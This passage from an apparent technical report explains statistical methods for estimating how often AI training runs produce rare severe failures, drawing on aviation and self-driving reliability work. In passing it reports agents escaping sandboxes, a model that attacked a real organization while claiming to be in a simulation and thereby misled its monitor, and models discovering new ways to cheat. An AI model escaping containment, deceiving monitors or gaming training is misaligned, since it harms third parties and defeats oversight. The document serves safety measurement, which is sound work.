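w(x) = P(x) / Q(x),

where P(x) is the probability that the original model would produce exactly that rollout and Q(x) is the probability that the proposal would. Anyone who can run both models can calculate these numbers, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate from *n* rollouts is

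p̂ = (w(x₁)h(x₁) + w(x₂)h(x₂) + … + w(xₙ)h(xₙ)) / n.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original model can. The proposal produces a rollout x with probability Q(x), and Q(x) times the weight is P(x), so each failure counts on average as much as it would in direct sampling.

Suppose the original model fails once in a million rollouts and the proposal fails in 20% of its rollouts, with every kind of failure 200,000 times as likely. Each failure then has a weight of 1/200,000. A thousand rollouts from the proposal contain about 200 failures, so the estimate is 200 × (1/200,000) / 1,000, or one in a million. Its relative error is about 6%. Direct sampling would need 250 million rollouts to get the same relative error.

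Real proposals amplify some failures much more than others. For example, the original model might fail in one in a million rollouts, with half of those failures being deleted files and half leaked passwords. The proposal might delete files in 20% of rollouts but leak a password in only 1 in 100,000. A deletion then has a weight of 1/400,000 and a leak has a weight of 1/20. A sample of 1,000 rollouts has a 99% chance of containing no leaks, which makes the estimate about half the true rate. The other 1% of the time, the estimate is about 50 times too high. The estimates still average to the true rate, but their relative error is 500%.

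Yang and colleagues separate the two sources of error with a formula that, for the relative error δ, amounts to

δ² = (1 − r + D) / (rn).

Here *r* is the proposal's failure rate, and *D* measures how uneven the failures' weights are (their variance divided by the square of their mean). *D* is 0 in the first example and about 5,000 in the second. A proposal that fails more often is therefore worse if it does so by repeating one kind of failure.

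### Effective sample size

The usual warning sign of uneven weights is a low *effective sample size*. For the *k* failures in a sample, it is

n_eff = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_k²).

If all *k* failures have equal weights, their effective sample size is *k*. If 199 failures have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 199, it is about 4, because a single rollout supplies half of the estimate. Analysts also calculate the effective sample size over all rollouts, including those without failures, to see how far the proposal has moved from the original model.

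A low effective sample size shows that the estimate is unreliable, but a high one does not show that it is reliable. In the example with deletions and leaks, the typical sample contains about 200 deletions with equal weights and no leaks. Its effective sample size is therefore about 200, the highest possible, yet the estimate misses half of the risk. Yang and colleagues warn that the measure can't detect failures that the proposal never produced, and they use it only as rough feedback while training their proposals.

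### Why long rollouts are hard

A rollout's weight is the product of one ratio for each token the model wrote, so small differences between the original model's token probabilities and the proposal's can compound into a very large difference over a whole rollout. If the original model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1.01 times the proposal's, the weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. With a ratio of 0.99, it is about 0.00004.

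In practice the ratios go both ways and partly cancel. Suppose that the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that a typical gap is about 5%. The share of the sample that remains effective after *L* tokens is then about e^(−0.0025·L):

| Tokens written by the model | Effective share of the sample |
|---|---|
| 100 | 78% |
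| 1,000 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 72 billion |

Rollouts from Alibaba's largest model average about 700,000 tokens. Even if the model wrote only a tenth of those, keeping 10% of the sample effective would require the proposal's token probabilities to typically stay within about 0.6% of the original model's. A proposal that close to the original will hardly fail more often, unless its few large differences fall exactly where the failure begins.

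Capping the ratio at each token does not solve the problem, because a cap of 1.01 still allows the probability of a 1,000-token rollout to change by a factor of 21,000.

### What importance sampling has achieved on language models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* builds its proposals by *activation steering*. It takes the average difference between a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adds a multiple of that difference to the activity while the model writes its answer. Two adjustments keep the importance weights manageable. One blends the steered model's token probabilities with the original model's. The other steers only the beginning of the answer and then switches back to the original model, so the probability ratio for every later token is exactly 1.

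The main test used 313 harmful requests and five small models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Sampling 10,000 answers to each request produced at least one harmful answer for 74% of them. Importance sampling estimated the probabilities of such answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. It also worked for milder failures, such as flattery and made-up facts, each tested with 20 leading questions.

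The comparison with direct sampling can't confirm the method's accuracy for very rare answers. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears about once in 10,000 direct samples, so the direct estimate has a relative error of around 100%. Direct sampling can't check estimates as low as the 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. The method also requires access to the model's internals and an AI judge that recognizes harm, and the team tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

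Yang and colleagues measured much rarer events by training the proposal. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the original model to raise a surrogate score that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely. A penalty keeps the copy's token probabilities close to the original's and grows stronger when the effective sample size falls below a target. In the main experiments, training used 38,400 rollouts per event.

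The team tested 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. Most events were the appearance of a chosen token anywhere in a continuation of 10 to 50 tokens. These events are harmless, but they allow a proper check because every ordinary rollout gives the token's probability at each step, even if the model never writes it. The team could therefore calculate reference probabilities near one in a billion to within about 1%.

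For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ and 50-token continuations, the trained proposal needed about 1,100 rollouts to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. For single-token events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the trained proposal reduced compute by more than 800-fold on average, even counting the compute used to train it.

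If the true rate is 1 in 100 million, an estimate "within a factor of ten" could be as high as 1 in 10 million or as low as 1 in a billion. That may be accurate enough to decide whether a run is clearly too dangerous, but not to tell whether a fix halved the rate.

The savings were also smaller for more complicated events. The largest saving was 35-fold when three chosen tokens had to appear in a given order, and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. For the most common ordered event, with a probability of about 1 in 390, the method took about 59 times as much compute as direct sampling because of the training.

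A real failure also lacks an obvious surrogate score. When the target was a chosen token, Yang and colleagues could use its probability as the score. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, they suggest scoring a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command. If harmless deletions also score high, the proposal only wastes some rollouts on them. But if some real failures score low, the proposal may rarely sample them, and their weights become huge when it does.

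*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly alters a text and favors changes that raise a score, which gradually leads to unusual outputs. It does not require training a proposal. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their token events, it accurately estimated the probabilities of moderately common ones but found no examples of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Small changes can easily get stuck among similar texts and never reach texts where the event happens in a different way.

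These studies fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's own randomness leads to an event. Wu and Hilton had earlier studied models that always choose the most probable token, so the randomness comes only from the input. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling over inputs often fails in that setting for the rarest events, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, because the search finds no input that triggers the event and the estimate is zero.

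### A one-in-a-million event in six steps

*Subset simulation* needs no second model. Au and Beck published it in 2001 to estimate small failure probabilities in structural engineering, and later applied it to earthquake risk. It treats a rare failure as the last of several increasingly severe events, each of which is fairly likely once the previous one has happened. If F₁ contains F₂, F₂ contains F₃, and so on up to the failure F_m, then

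P(F_m) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_{m−1}).

The vertical bar means "given that". For example, a building might sway more than 10 centimeters in one storm out of ten, more than 20 centimeters in a tenth of those storms, and so on up to the sway at which it collapses.

The method chooses these levels as it goes. The analyst draws 1,000 ordinary samples, scores how close each came to failure, and keeps the 100 highest-scoring. The lowest score among those 100 becomes the first level, which about 10% of ordinary samples exceed. The analyst then makes small random changes to each of the 100, accepting a change only if the score stays above the level. Some changes that meet this condition are also rejected, so that the samples keep their original relative probabilities. This produces 900 new samples, and the 100 highest-scoring of all 1,000 set the next level.

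For a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁶, six steps of 0.1 are enough. The first step takes 1,000 evaluations and each of the other five takes 900, for a total of 5,500. The squared relative error of one step is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. If the steps are independent, the six squared errors add up to 0.054, which gives a relative error of 23%. Direct sampling would need 1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.054), or about 18.5 million rollouts, for the same precision.

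Subset simulation's advantage over direct sampling grows as failures become rarer. It can estimate a probability of one in a billion in nine steps, using 8,200 evaluations with an ideal error of 28%, while direct sampling would need about 12 billion rollouts. Each tenfold drop in probability adds one step to subset simulation but multiplies the rollouts needed for direct sampling by ten.

The 23% error is a best case because samples made by slightly changing the same starting point resemble one another. If this triples the squared error of each step after the first, the total error rises to 38%. Splitting fails more seriously when all 100 survivors at some level are of one kind and the most likely route to failure starts from a different kind.

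*Multilevel splitting* uses the same product of probabilities, and researchers applied it to neural networks before they applied subset simulation to chatbots. Webb and colleagues used it in 2019 to measure how often image-recognition networks violate a safety threshold. Parulekar and Liu later applied it to the internal activity of very small language models, with one to four layers. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the best earlier one on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A laboratory deciding whether to start a dangerous run might reasonably prefer overestimates.

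### RareTrap and the need for a graded score

Eshra and colleagues measured overlong replies with RareTrap, a method that applies subset simulation to language models that the tester can reach only by sending prompts. Words are hard to change by small amounts, so each prompt starts as a list of 200 random numbers. A fixed formula, derived from the vocabulary of a small helper model, converts the numbers into a 40-token prompt. Changing the numbers slightly gives a related prompt.

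In one test, the event was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. The levels were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability from 3,700 evaluations was about 1 in 3,000, so the same number of direct samples would have contained about one such reply. For GPT-5.4, at an even higher reasoning effort, the estimate was 1.3% from 1,900 evaluations.

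Eshra and colleagues caution that these are not deployment rates, because the artificial prompts depend on the helper model. When they replaced one helper with another, the estimated rate of severely repetitive replies by Qwen3.8-27B fell from 5% to 0.09%. Anthropic's safety filter also blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Sonnet, which suggests that those prompts looked little like normal requests. RareTrap's estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four cases where the team compared them, but the team does not claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events.

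Length works well as a score for this method because a reply of 8,000 tokens is closer to 20,000 than a reply of 800 is. A verdict of "failed" or "did not fail" doesn't show how close a reply came to failing. If the failure occurs once in a million rollouts, the first 1,000 samples will almost certainly all score zero, so there is no best 100 to keep. A score with only a few possible values causes a milder version of this problem, because hundreds of samples may tie at the level, and more than 10% of the samples then pass it.

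The ideal score for a half-finished rollout is the probability that it will end in failure. At the start of the rollout, this probability is the number the laboratory wants to estimate. Calculating it exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, and GPT-2 can write about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten tokens.

Researchers have therefore tried to learn the score. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) trains functions that predict how a partial text will turn out, and draws more samples from the promising partial texts. Yang and colleagues point out that training such a function for a yes-or-no event requires examples of the event, which are missing. *SCARCE* (2026) also uses a learned score, which replaces the hand-written one in subset simulation.

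For an agent, a score could count the stages completed on the way to a known kind of harm, such as finding a password, using it, and copying private data. This count doesn't help with sudden failures, because an agent that deletes a database with one mistaken command may have scored zero until then.

### Finding failures with help from a weaker model

Examples can also come from a related model that fails more often. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) used earlier versions of the agent under test. One of its agents had to keep a simulated human body standing. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical trained agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a direct test as long as the training could have found no falls.

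The team used records of many falls from earlier in the agent's training to train a small network to predict the probability of failure from a given starting position. Testing the final agent from the positions the network rated most dangerous took a median of 33 episodes to find a fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In a driving game, finding a crash took 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

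Measuring how often the agent fails is harder than finding one failure, because the test has to cover every kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, choosing each starting position with probability proportional to its ordinary probability times √*f*(x), then weighting the results to correct for this. They proved that the square root gives the smallest error if *f* is accurate. An inaccurate *f* makes the estimate noisier but leaves it unbiased, provided that *f* is never zero where failures can happen.

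For example, if 1% of starting positions have a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and the rest have a rate of 1 in 100 million, the rule assigns half of the episodes to the risky 1%. The test then needs about 1/25 as many episodes as direct sampling. Choosing starting positions can't reduce that number much further in this example, because even from the risky ones the agent fails only once in 10,000 episodes.

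In the experiments, to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three 95% of the time, the guided test needed 15,000 episodes for the standing task, 34 times fewer than the 510,000 needed with direct sampling. For the driving game, it needed 750 instead of 11,000. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running direct sampling alongside the guided test, which at most doubles the number of episodes, and using the direct result if it contains several failures.

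A laboratory can also make a less safe variant of a language model, for example by removing the internal feature that leads it to refuse requests. Instead of weighting the variant's outputs, it can blend the two models. At each token, the blended score is

α × (original model's score) + (1 − α) × (less safe variant's score).

The model is the unsafe variant at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. The laboratory measures the failure rate at values of α where failures are common and extends the trend to α = 1. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.4, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.8, the forecast for the original model is 0.01%.

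On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the logarithm of the rate at which the model complied with harmful requests was nearly linear in α, at least for rates below 50%. The experiment used requests that the model had refused in all 100 attempts. Extrapolating the line could identify which of these requests the model would sometimes answer within 100,000 attempts, using up to 30 times fewer rollouts than direct sampling. It also did better than importance sampling with the same unsafe variant. But the experiment tested sorting requests into two groups, which is easier than estimating each rate, and the line may not stay straight.

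### When two models fail in different ways

Every method that relies on a second model depends on that model failing in similar ways to the original. Suppose an agent leaks passwords by email in 1 of 100,000 rollouts and through a public log in 1 of a million. A less safe variant leaks through the log half of the time and never by email. As the blend of the two models moves toward the original, log leaks become predictably rarer, and the forecast is one in a million. The true rate of leaks is 11 in a million. Importance sampling with this variant would make the same error, and the effective sample size might still be high because the log leaks could all have similar weights.

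Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their approach requires the earlier agents to find the same situations difficult as the final one, but not to fail as often. That is plausible for balance, where an awkward posture is awkward for every version of the agent, but less so for misbehavior that training itself creates. The agent in Road Runner learned late in training to wait in a corner for its pursuer, and testing its earlier versions would not have revealed that the corner was dangerous. If a language model discovers a new way to cheat near the end of a run, earlier checkpoints would be a poor guide for the same reason.

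In the standing task, Uesato and colleagues also restarted the agent from every position where it had fallen during training. One of the final agents could handle all of these positions but still fell from others.

Mixing in rollouts from the original model limits how large the weights can get. If a tenth of all rollouts come from the original model and the weights take this into account, no weight can be larger than 10. The estimate is then correct on average even for failures that the proposal never produces, but these failures appear only about as often as in a direct test a tenth of the size.

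### How much of this works for agents with tools

The language-model experiments covered single replies or short continuations, so any claim about agents that work for hours is a projection. One reason the methods might extend to such agents is that the computer environment doesn't affect the importance weights, as long as both models work in identical sandboxes. The chance that a command returns a particular result is then the same in P(x) and Q(x), so it cancels. The weights depend only on the agent's own tokens, though an agent may write many thousands of them.

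Keeping the importance weights stable over so many tokens probably requires changing the agent's behavior at only a few points. Suppose a failure takes three decisions, each with a probability of 1 in 100. A proposal that raises each probability to 1 in 2 and changes nothing else fails in one rollout out of eight, and every failure has the same weight of 8 in a million, however long the episode. But it is hard to know which decisions matter before seeing the failure.

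Choosing risky tasks more often, following Uesato and colleagues, avoids the problem of length. A laboratory knows how often each training task comes up, so an episode's weight depends on a single ratio for the choice of task and not on its tokens. The laboratory can use data from earlier checkpoints to predict which tasks are risky. This looks like the most practical of these methods for current training runs, and it could perhaps require tens of times fewer episodes when the risk is concentrated in a small share of tasks. It would help very little if every task carried the same tiny risk.

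Splitting could help even more where harm develops in stages. Whenever an agent finds a password, for example, the laboratory could save the sandbox and the agent's working memory, then continue from that point ten times with fresh randomness. DeepSeek's training system can already pause an episode and resume it later, so part of what this requires exists. But the continuations have to be separate, and an episode can't be completely rewound once the agent has contacted an outside server.

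The monitor's mistakes also distort the estimate more in weighted samples. If the monitor wrongly flags one ordinary rollout with a weight near 1 in a sample of 1,000, the estimate rises by about 0.001, which is a thousand times a true rate of one in a million. Reviewers therefore have to read the flagged rollouts with the largest weights by hand. This is feasible because there may be only a few hundred flags, whereas testing millions of rollouts directly would produce thousands.

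Finally, a proposal model that attacks computer systems in a fifth of its rollouts is much more dangerous to run than the model it helps to measure. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have reached real systems from environments meant to contain them. A laboratory that deliberately trains an agent to fail more often would need to isolate that test more strongly than the training run.

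## How low a failure rate testing can demonstrate

Rare-event simulation can miss failures that its second model or score does not cover. A laboratory might therefore prefer simpler evidence, such as a long series of ordinary rollouts without a severe event. Aircraft and nuclear engineers have studied for decades how much such a record can prove. No feasible amount of testing can demonstrate the low failure rates that the most critical systems require.

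### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Two papers argued in 1993 that testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a flight-control system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

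Butler and Finelli found one exception, for programs that can be tested much faster than they run in use. If a program makes one decision a month and testers can check a decision in a tenth of a second, the same test takes 16 days. Testing can't be sped up this way for flight-control software, which makes ten or more decisions a second, or for rollouts, since a test rollout takes about as long as a training rollout.

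Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect from a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it survives another *t* hours is

P = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the odds of another 1,000 are even, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first see a billion. Such reliability matters because, even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one in 30 years.

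Self-driving cars are a more recent case. In the United States, human drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same hundred cars.

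Ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo has come close to the smaller figure. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles through March, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers had on the same routes. This is strong evidence of safety, but Waymo gathered it by operating the cars commercially. A laboratory that wants assurance about a training run needs the evidence before the run starts.

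### A test 58 times as large as the run

Suppose a laboratory plans a run of a billion rollouts and wants a 95% chance of no severe event. The probability of a severe event per rollout can then be at most 5.1 × 10⁻¹¹, or about 1 in 20 billion. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 58 billion test rollouts without a severe event.

The factor of 58 is the same for every run. If *N* is the size of the run, *n* the size of the test and *p* the highest tolerable rate, then

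(1 − p)^N = 0.95 and (1 − p)^n = 0.05,

so n/N = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

The failure rate cancels out, so the ratio of test size to run size depends only on the two percentages. A larger run needs a lower failure rate, which takes a proportionally larger test to demonstrate. The 2,304-episode robot-planning run would need about 135,000 clean test episodes, and R1-Zero would need about 311 million clean outputs. The test for the billion-rollout run would take 53 years on one unit of DeepSeek's infrastructure, at 3 million sandboxes a day.

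| Required chance of a run with no severe event | Confidence | Size of the test, in runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 4.3 |
| 95% | 50% | 14 |
| 95% | 95% | 58 |
| 99% | 95% | 298 |
| 99% | 99% | 458 |

Even a model that is safe enough will probably fail this test. If its failure rate is exactly at the limit, it has only a 5% chance of completing 58 billion rollouts without an event. To have a 95% chance, its rate must be 58 times lower than the limit. A test that allows one event needs about 92 billion rollouts.

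The test can also be more dangerous than the run. At the highest tolerable rate, 58 billion rollouts would produce three severe events on average, just as 275 million miles at the human rate would cause three deaths. The laboratory could isolate the test more strongly than the run, but the extra isolation might then be the reason no severe events occurred.

Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a smaller factor. For a 95% chance of a clean run, t₀/(t₀ + t) must equal 0.95, so the test must be 19 times as long as the run. That chance is an average over every failure rate that the test has left plausible. The factor of 58 comes from a stricter standard, 95% confidence that the rate itself is low enough. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a laboratory that met this standard would have a 98% chance of a clean run.

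### Adding confidence from before the test

A laboratory knows something about its model before testing, and *conservative Bayesian inference* is a way to use that knowledge without overstating it. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, and with zero events the choice of prior can decide the result. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, started instead from an expert's limited confidence in a claim. The analyst states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below ε", and then uses the prior that gives the least favorable answer among those that fit the statement.

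Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked this out for self-driving cars. Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let *p* be the higher rate that the test is meant to rule out. After *n* clean trials, the least favorable prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above *p*, where an unsafe system is hardest to detect. The confidence that the rate is at most *p* is then

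θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

With 90% prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million failure-free miles, instead of 275 million, are enough to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. With 10% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million.

The same formula applies to the billion-rollout run. Let ε be one hundredth of the tolerable rate, or about 1 in 2 trillion rollouts:

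| Prior confidence that the rate is at most ε | Clean test rollouts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 101 billion |
| 50% | 58 billion |
| 90% | 15 billion |
| 95% | 0 |

In this example, prior knowledge reduces the amount of testing needed only if the laboratory already thinks the model is more likely than not to be extremely safe. If the laboratory already puts that probability at 95%, the test is unnecessary.

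The prior confidence is therefore the method's weak premise. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how many similar systems proved as safe as their developers expected, or on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. No laboratory has a record of models that misbehave less than once in 2 trillion rollouts. A sandbox is closer to a subsystem that engineers can verify, although the open connection in Anthropic's evaluations came from an ordinary configuration error.

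The method also requires much more testing after a failure. In one of the paper's examples, a single death raises the requirement to 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible. No amount of testing without failures can support a rate below ε, because the analyst has stated no belief about how far below ε the rate might be.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, emphasize that the least favorable prior for one claim may not be the least favorable for another. An analyst who finds the least favorable prior for "the rate is below *p*" and reuses it to predict the chance of a clean run can get an overly optimistic answer, even though the prior was conservative for the first claim.

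The formula also assumes independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if the trials may be correlated and the other evidence is weak, additional failure-free trials can eventually reduce the confidence a cautious analyst should have. Rollouts that share environments and prompts can be correlated.

### Breaking a harm into steps

Regulators have often responded to the limits of testing by relying less on software. Littlewood and Strigini report that the British nuclear industry's guidelines never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand. Aviation authorities set no numerical target for software errors because they did not trust any method of measuring them. The industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of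 Statistics* notes, that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

If no single part can be shown to be reliable enough, several barriers may be. Engineers analyze such designs with a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an unwanted outcome back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Where every failure in a combination has to happen, the probabilities multiply:

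P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × P(containment fails, given a success).

Subset simulation uses the same kind of product. Here is how it could reach the limit for a billion-rollout run:

| Step | Highest rate | Trials without a failure needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts a break-in | 1 in 10,000 rollouts | 30,000 rollouts |
| The attempt succeeds | 1 in 1,000 attempts | 3,000 attempts |
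| Containment fails to stop the harm | 1 in 2,000 successes | 6,000 successes |
| All three | 1 in 20 billion rollouts | 39,000 trials |

The test would need somewhat more trials for 95% confidence in all three limits at once, but still far fewer than 58 billion. This reduction depends on testing the later steps more often than they naturally occur. If the model makes one attempt per 10,000 rollouts, collecting 3,000 natural attempts would take 30 million rollouts, so the laboratory has to provoke or script attempts. Those attempts may be easier to stop than the ones the model would make by itself.

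A more fundamental problem is that one cause can defeat several barriers. Suppose that in 1 of every 100 million rollouts, a configuration error exposes a real target, leaves it unprotected and switches off the containment, and that the agent always attacks when this happens. The rate of harm is then about 1 in 100 million, 200 times the product in the table. A billion-rollout run would have ten severe events on average instead of 0.05. Yet tests of the separate steps would give nearly the same results, because this cause hardly changes the overall rate of any of them.

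Butler and Finelli describe this trap in software that runs several independently written versions of a program and takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failures, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the failures were independent.

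Knight and Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for every programmer.

An AI agent and its monitor can also fail for the same reason. Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation probably helped it excuse its attack on a real organization, and the same claim misled Anthropic's monitor. Measuring the two failure rates separately and multiplying them would have underestimated the risk. The last two factors therefore have to be measured in tests that preserve whatever made the earlier steps go wrong.

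### Counting near misses

Near misses are far more common than disasters, so counting them and scaling down to estimate the disaster rate could take much less testing. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a self-driving fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches the human death rate, but only 3.9 million without an injury to match the rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million without a crash to match the rate of reported crashes.

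Waymo (2026) reports that over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, its cars had 86% fewer crashes with injuries and 94% fewer crashes that set off an airbag than human drivers would have had. Both reductions are statistically significant. But human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars had none, that would be weak evidence of a lower rate, because drivers with the human rate would have a 30% chance of the same result.

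Inferring fewer deaths from fewer crashes assumes that the ratio of deaths to crashes stays the same. A test with no severe events can't supply the corresponding ratio of severe events to near misses. If *n* rollouts contain *m* near misses and no severe event, the near-miss rate is m/n, and by the rule of three at most 3/m of near misses turn severe. Multiplying the two gives 3/n, the same bound as counting severe events alone. Near misses improve the estimate only if the laboratory knows the ratio from another source, such as earlier runs or deliberate tests of its safeguards.

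The ratio of near misses to escapes in an earlier run may not hold for a more capable model. Suppose a model tries to escape the sandbox 1,000 times in one run and fails 999 times. In the next run, a model that is better at hacking tries only 100 times but succeeds in half of them. Near misses have fallen from 999 to 50, and escapes have risen from 1 to 50.

Some severe events also have no near misses of the kind being counted. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on the trend in "disengagements", when control of a self-driving car passes to a human driver. A car that doesn't detect a danger may crash without disengaging first. Similarly, a count of blocked network requests would not include an agent that deletes a database using its legitimate access. A rise in near misses is still a good reason to stop and investigate, but a fall is weak evidence that severe events have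 become rarer.

### Fixed software and a model in training

Aircraft engineers can at least test the software that will fly. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests support a claim about reliability only if they use the same version of the software that the claim is about. Training makes a new version of the model at every update, so tests of one version don't meet this condition for later ones. R1-Zero's training had 10,400 steps.

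Before a run starts, most of the models that will produce its rollouts do not exist. Even 58 billion clean rollouts from the first checkpoint would not show how the last checkpoint will behave. A laboratory could instead divide the 58 billion test rollouts among all the checkpoints, in proportion to the number of training rollouts each one produces. That would bound the average failure rate for the whole run, but the testing could not be finished until training had nearly ended.

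Reusing tests from earlier versions requires an assumption about what the update changed. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million clean miles on its old software, enough to support the claim for that software given their 90% prior. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new software is no worse, the new software needs another 19 million clean miles. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, more than the old version did, partly because it no longer has its own 90% prior.

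Confidence that the model has not become worse falls over a long training run. If each of 100 stages has an independent 99% chance of leaving the model no worse, the chance that all 100 do is about 37%. Confidence should be lower still if training rewards the misbehavior.

A change of environment causes a similar loss even when the system stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) models a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions, assuming 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. There, 1,000 clean winter scenarios counted for as much as about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving added less and less. A laboratory that changes its mix of training tasks should also expect its earlier evidence to count for less, though how much less would depend on the assumptions.

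A laboratory can record a rollout completely and restart it from a saved state, which it cannot do with a flight. This is most useful when a safeguard blocks an action, because the laboratory then does not know whether the action would have caused harm. For autonomous cars, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how analysts log each decision with its inputs and software version, then reconstruct what would have happened if the safety monitor had not stepped in. For an agent, the laboratory could restore the saved state in an isolated copy of the sandbox, remove the block and let the rollout continue.

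Demonstrating a low failure rate requires sufficiently detailed records. Salako and Muhammad show that a log that counts a monitor's failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the analyst is cautious. A training log that records only "request blocked" has the same weakness, because it doesn't distinguish a harmless download from an attempted break-in.

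Replays also don't count as new rollouts. A thousand continuations from one blocked request can show how often that situation would have ended in harm, but they provide only one observation of the model getting into it.

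## Tracking the failure rate while the run is under way

Tests before a run can't cover models that don't exist yet, so a laboratory also has to measure misbehavior during the run. The rate may change while the team measures it, and a team that checks the data every day will see many alarming patterns that are only chance.

### Fitting a curve to a falling rate

Engineers developing a new machine test a prototype, fix what breaks and test again, so they also deal with a changing failure rate. As the National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) recounts, J. T. Duane studied tests of complex aircraft accessories in the early 1960s. The total number of failures rose roughly in a straight line with total test time when both were on logarithmic scales. Crow later turned this pattern into a statistical model, in which failures follow a Poisson process with a changing rate. The expected number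 of failures by time *t* is

N(t) = λt^β.

Here λ is a scale constant, not the expected count it stood for earlier. The rate is constant if β is 1, falls if β is below 1 and rises if β is above 1. The rate at time t is λβt^(β−1), which is β times the average rate so far. Time can also be measured in trials. The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* uses missions or launches for equipment that works only once, and a laboratory can use rollouts.

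Suppose a run has 10 events in its first million rollouts and 20 by ten million. The total doubled while the rollouts grew tenfold, so β is log 2 / log 10, or 0.30. Under the model, the total should double with every further tenfold increase in rollouts.

| Rollouts | Total events, by the curve | Total events, at a constant 2 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 20 | 20 |
| 100 million | 40 | 200 |
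| 1 billion | 80 | 2,000 |
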